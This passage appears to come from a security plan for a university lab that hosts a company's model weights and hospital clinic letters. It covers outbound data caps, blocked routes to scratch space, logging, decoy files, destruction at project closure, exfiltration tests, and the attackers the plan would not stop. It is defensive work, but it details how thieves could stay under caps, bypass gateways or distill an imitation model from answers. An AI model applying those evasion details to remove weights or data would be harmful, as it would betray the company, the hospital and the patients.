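A daily cap alone is also not enough, because the project lasts 365 days and a thief who stayed under the cap could take the weights in 140. The laboratory therefore adds a limit of 10 GB for the whole project. Six researchers who each receive 1,000 answers of 4 KB a day use 24 MB a day, or 6 GB over 250 working days, which leaves some room for charts and tables. RAND advises treating a model as at least ten times smaller than its file, which would put this one at 14 GB, still above the limit. If the team reaches 10 GB early, the custodians have to find out why before they allow more.

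The team first caps traffic at 1 GB a day, because nobody knows yet how much the work will produce. After a month it lowers the cap to 100 MB. It can also compress the text of the answers before sending them, which *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests as a way to set stricter limits without harming legitimate users.

#### Work that uses up the cap

A remote desktop that uses 1 megabit a second sends out 3.6 GB in an eight-hour day, which is more than these caps allow, so researchers have to use a text terminal.

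Interpretability data are even larger. A model of this size might have 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers for every token, the short piece of text a model processes as a unit. At two bytes a number, that is 1.3 MB per token. A 3 KB clinic letter has about 750 tokens, so recording every layer's output for one letter produces almost 1 GB. The postdoc has to analyse these data inside the enclave and send out only the result. Thiergart and colleagues recommend the same approach to save outgoing capacity.

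The cap must also cover every route out. If the service node could write to the cluster's shared scratch space over a 100-gigabit interconnect, it could copy the full model there in about 11 seconds, and any of the 300 users might then be able to copy it off the cluster. The node can therefore write only to the project's volumes and the log server, which limits how much it accepts. The gateway counts outgoing bytes on a separate machine, so an intruder with root on the service node cannot reset the total.

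#### Where caps work

This laboratory can set a low cap because it has only six users. A large commercial service would need a much higher one. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a rough estimate that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so a cap alone would delay a thief by about a day. One reader objects that somebody would notice if every real request failed for 24 hours. The objection is sound, because a thief who wants to stay hidden can use only the capacity that customers leave free. At the laboratory, where normal traffic uses 24 MB of the 100 MB daily cap, that leaves 76 MB a day.

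There is little public evidence of how well caps work. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025 and expected them to become strict enough only over time. It reported that setting them had already helped by forcing it to find out what data were leaving its systems.

Volume caps work for the weights of a large model but not for records. Even with a cap of 100 MB a day, someone could take every clinic letter on the first day. The cap protects the adapter only slightly better, and the adapter may contain details from the letters. The laboratory therefore runs separate services for the original and fine-tuned models. Answers from the original model can leave automatically under the cap. Only the four people named in the DUA can query the fine-tuned model, and its answers stay inside until a person has checked them.

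### Logging and destruction

The logs record every mount of the two volumes, every release of a key, every large read, and the number of bytes each account sends out. The logs go to a server that the project's administrators cannot change. Prompts stay in the letters volume because they may contain patient data.

The weights are easier to monitor than most research data because the service reads the whole file when it starts and rarely reads it again. If the service started twice in March, the storage servers should record about 280 GB of reads, plus those for any approved jobs on the second node. A total of 420 GB with no such jobs suggests that somebody read the model a third time. This check will catch a careless insider more reliably than a skilled thief, who might copy the weights from the node's memory without reading the file again.

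In the weights volume, staff also leave a decoy, a large file of random numbers that looks like a backup of the model. Nobody has a reason to open it, so any attempt triggers an alert. Anthropic uses decoys too, though it does not describe them.

On 31 January 2028 the university closes the project:

1. The team sends its last results through output checking, and staff stop the service.
2. Staff search the cluster for copies. Checksums miss converted copies, so staff also look for large files in the usual model formats.
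3. Each team member checks home directories and laptops for adapters, which are too small to stand out by size.
4. The custodians destroy both volumes' keys, including the recovery copies, and staff restart the nodes and delete the files.
5. The university sends the company and the hospital separate records of what it destroyed.

After that, the team cannot rerun its own experiments. Michaelov and colleagues describe the same problem with commercial models that providers have withdrawn. Before she signs, the professor can reduce the problem by asking the company to keep this exact version for a few years and let reviewers query it.

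### Signs of failure and how to test for them

Each control needs a test that could show it has stopped working. Thiergart and colleagues also require regular attempts to get data out. Staff should use random data for these tests, never the real weights or letters.

| Sign of failure | What it may mean | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A mount from an unexpected node | Wrong address range or a stolen key | Try to mount both volumes from an ordinary node, which should fail and raise an alert |
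| Large reads by one account | Someone is copying the model | Read the decoy from a test account and see how soon staff can name the account |
| Model files in scratch space | A route around the gateway | Put a 35 GB dummy model and a 200 MB dummy adapter in scratch under dull names, and see whether the search finds them |
| More outgoing data than usual | Theft, or a badly designed experiment | Try to send 2 GB from the service node by every available route |
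| Patient text in an approved result | Weak output checking | Submit an invented clinic letter inside a long file of answers |
| A key that outlives the project | Incomplete closure | Ask the key service for both keys from a former project node, then try to open an encrypted test file |

Staff run the first five tests before the real weights arrive and repeat them every three months. They should also run them after any change to the network or the scheduler, because an administrator fixing an unrelated problem could easily reconnect the service node to scratch space. The search of scratch space will probably miss the dummy adapter at first. If adjusting the search doesn't fix this, the university has to rely on keeping adapters inside the enclave.

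### Whom the plan does not stop

The plan would probably not stop a skilled state attacker, who might use an unknown flaw in the gateway or alter the firmware of the borrowed node. It would not stop the two custodians if they worked together. An administrator who builds the service node's software image could also add a program that copies the weights once the model has loaded, although the caps would limit how fast the copy could leave over the network.

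Even confidential computing may not stop someone who can open the server and use the hardware probes that Jain and colleagues describe. Limits on network traffic also don't stop an insider from carrying a disk out of the machine room. The tamper-proof module that Gekker and colleagues rank among their priorities is still future work, so the university cannot buy one yet.

An approved researcher can still misuse what the service gives her. She can photograph a clinic letter on her screen, or save the model's answers and use them to train an imitation. The 6 GB of text that the team expects to receive is roughly 1.5 billion tokens, which is plenty to train one, and collecting it would not trigger the caps. Checks on query patterns might also miss her if she asks sensible medical questions all year, because her queries would look much like her colleagues'.
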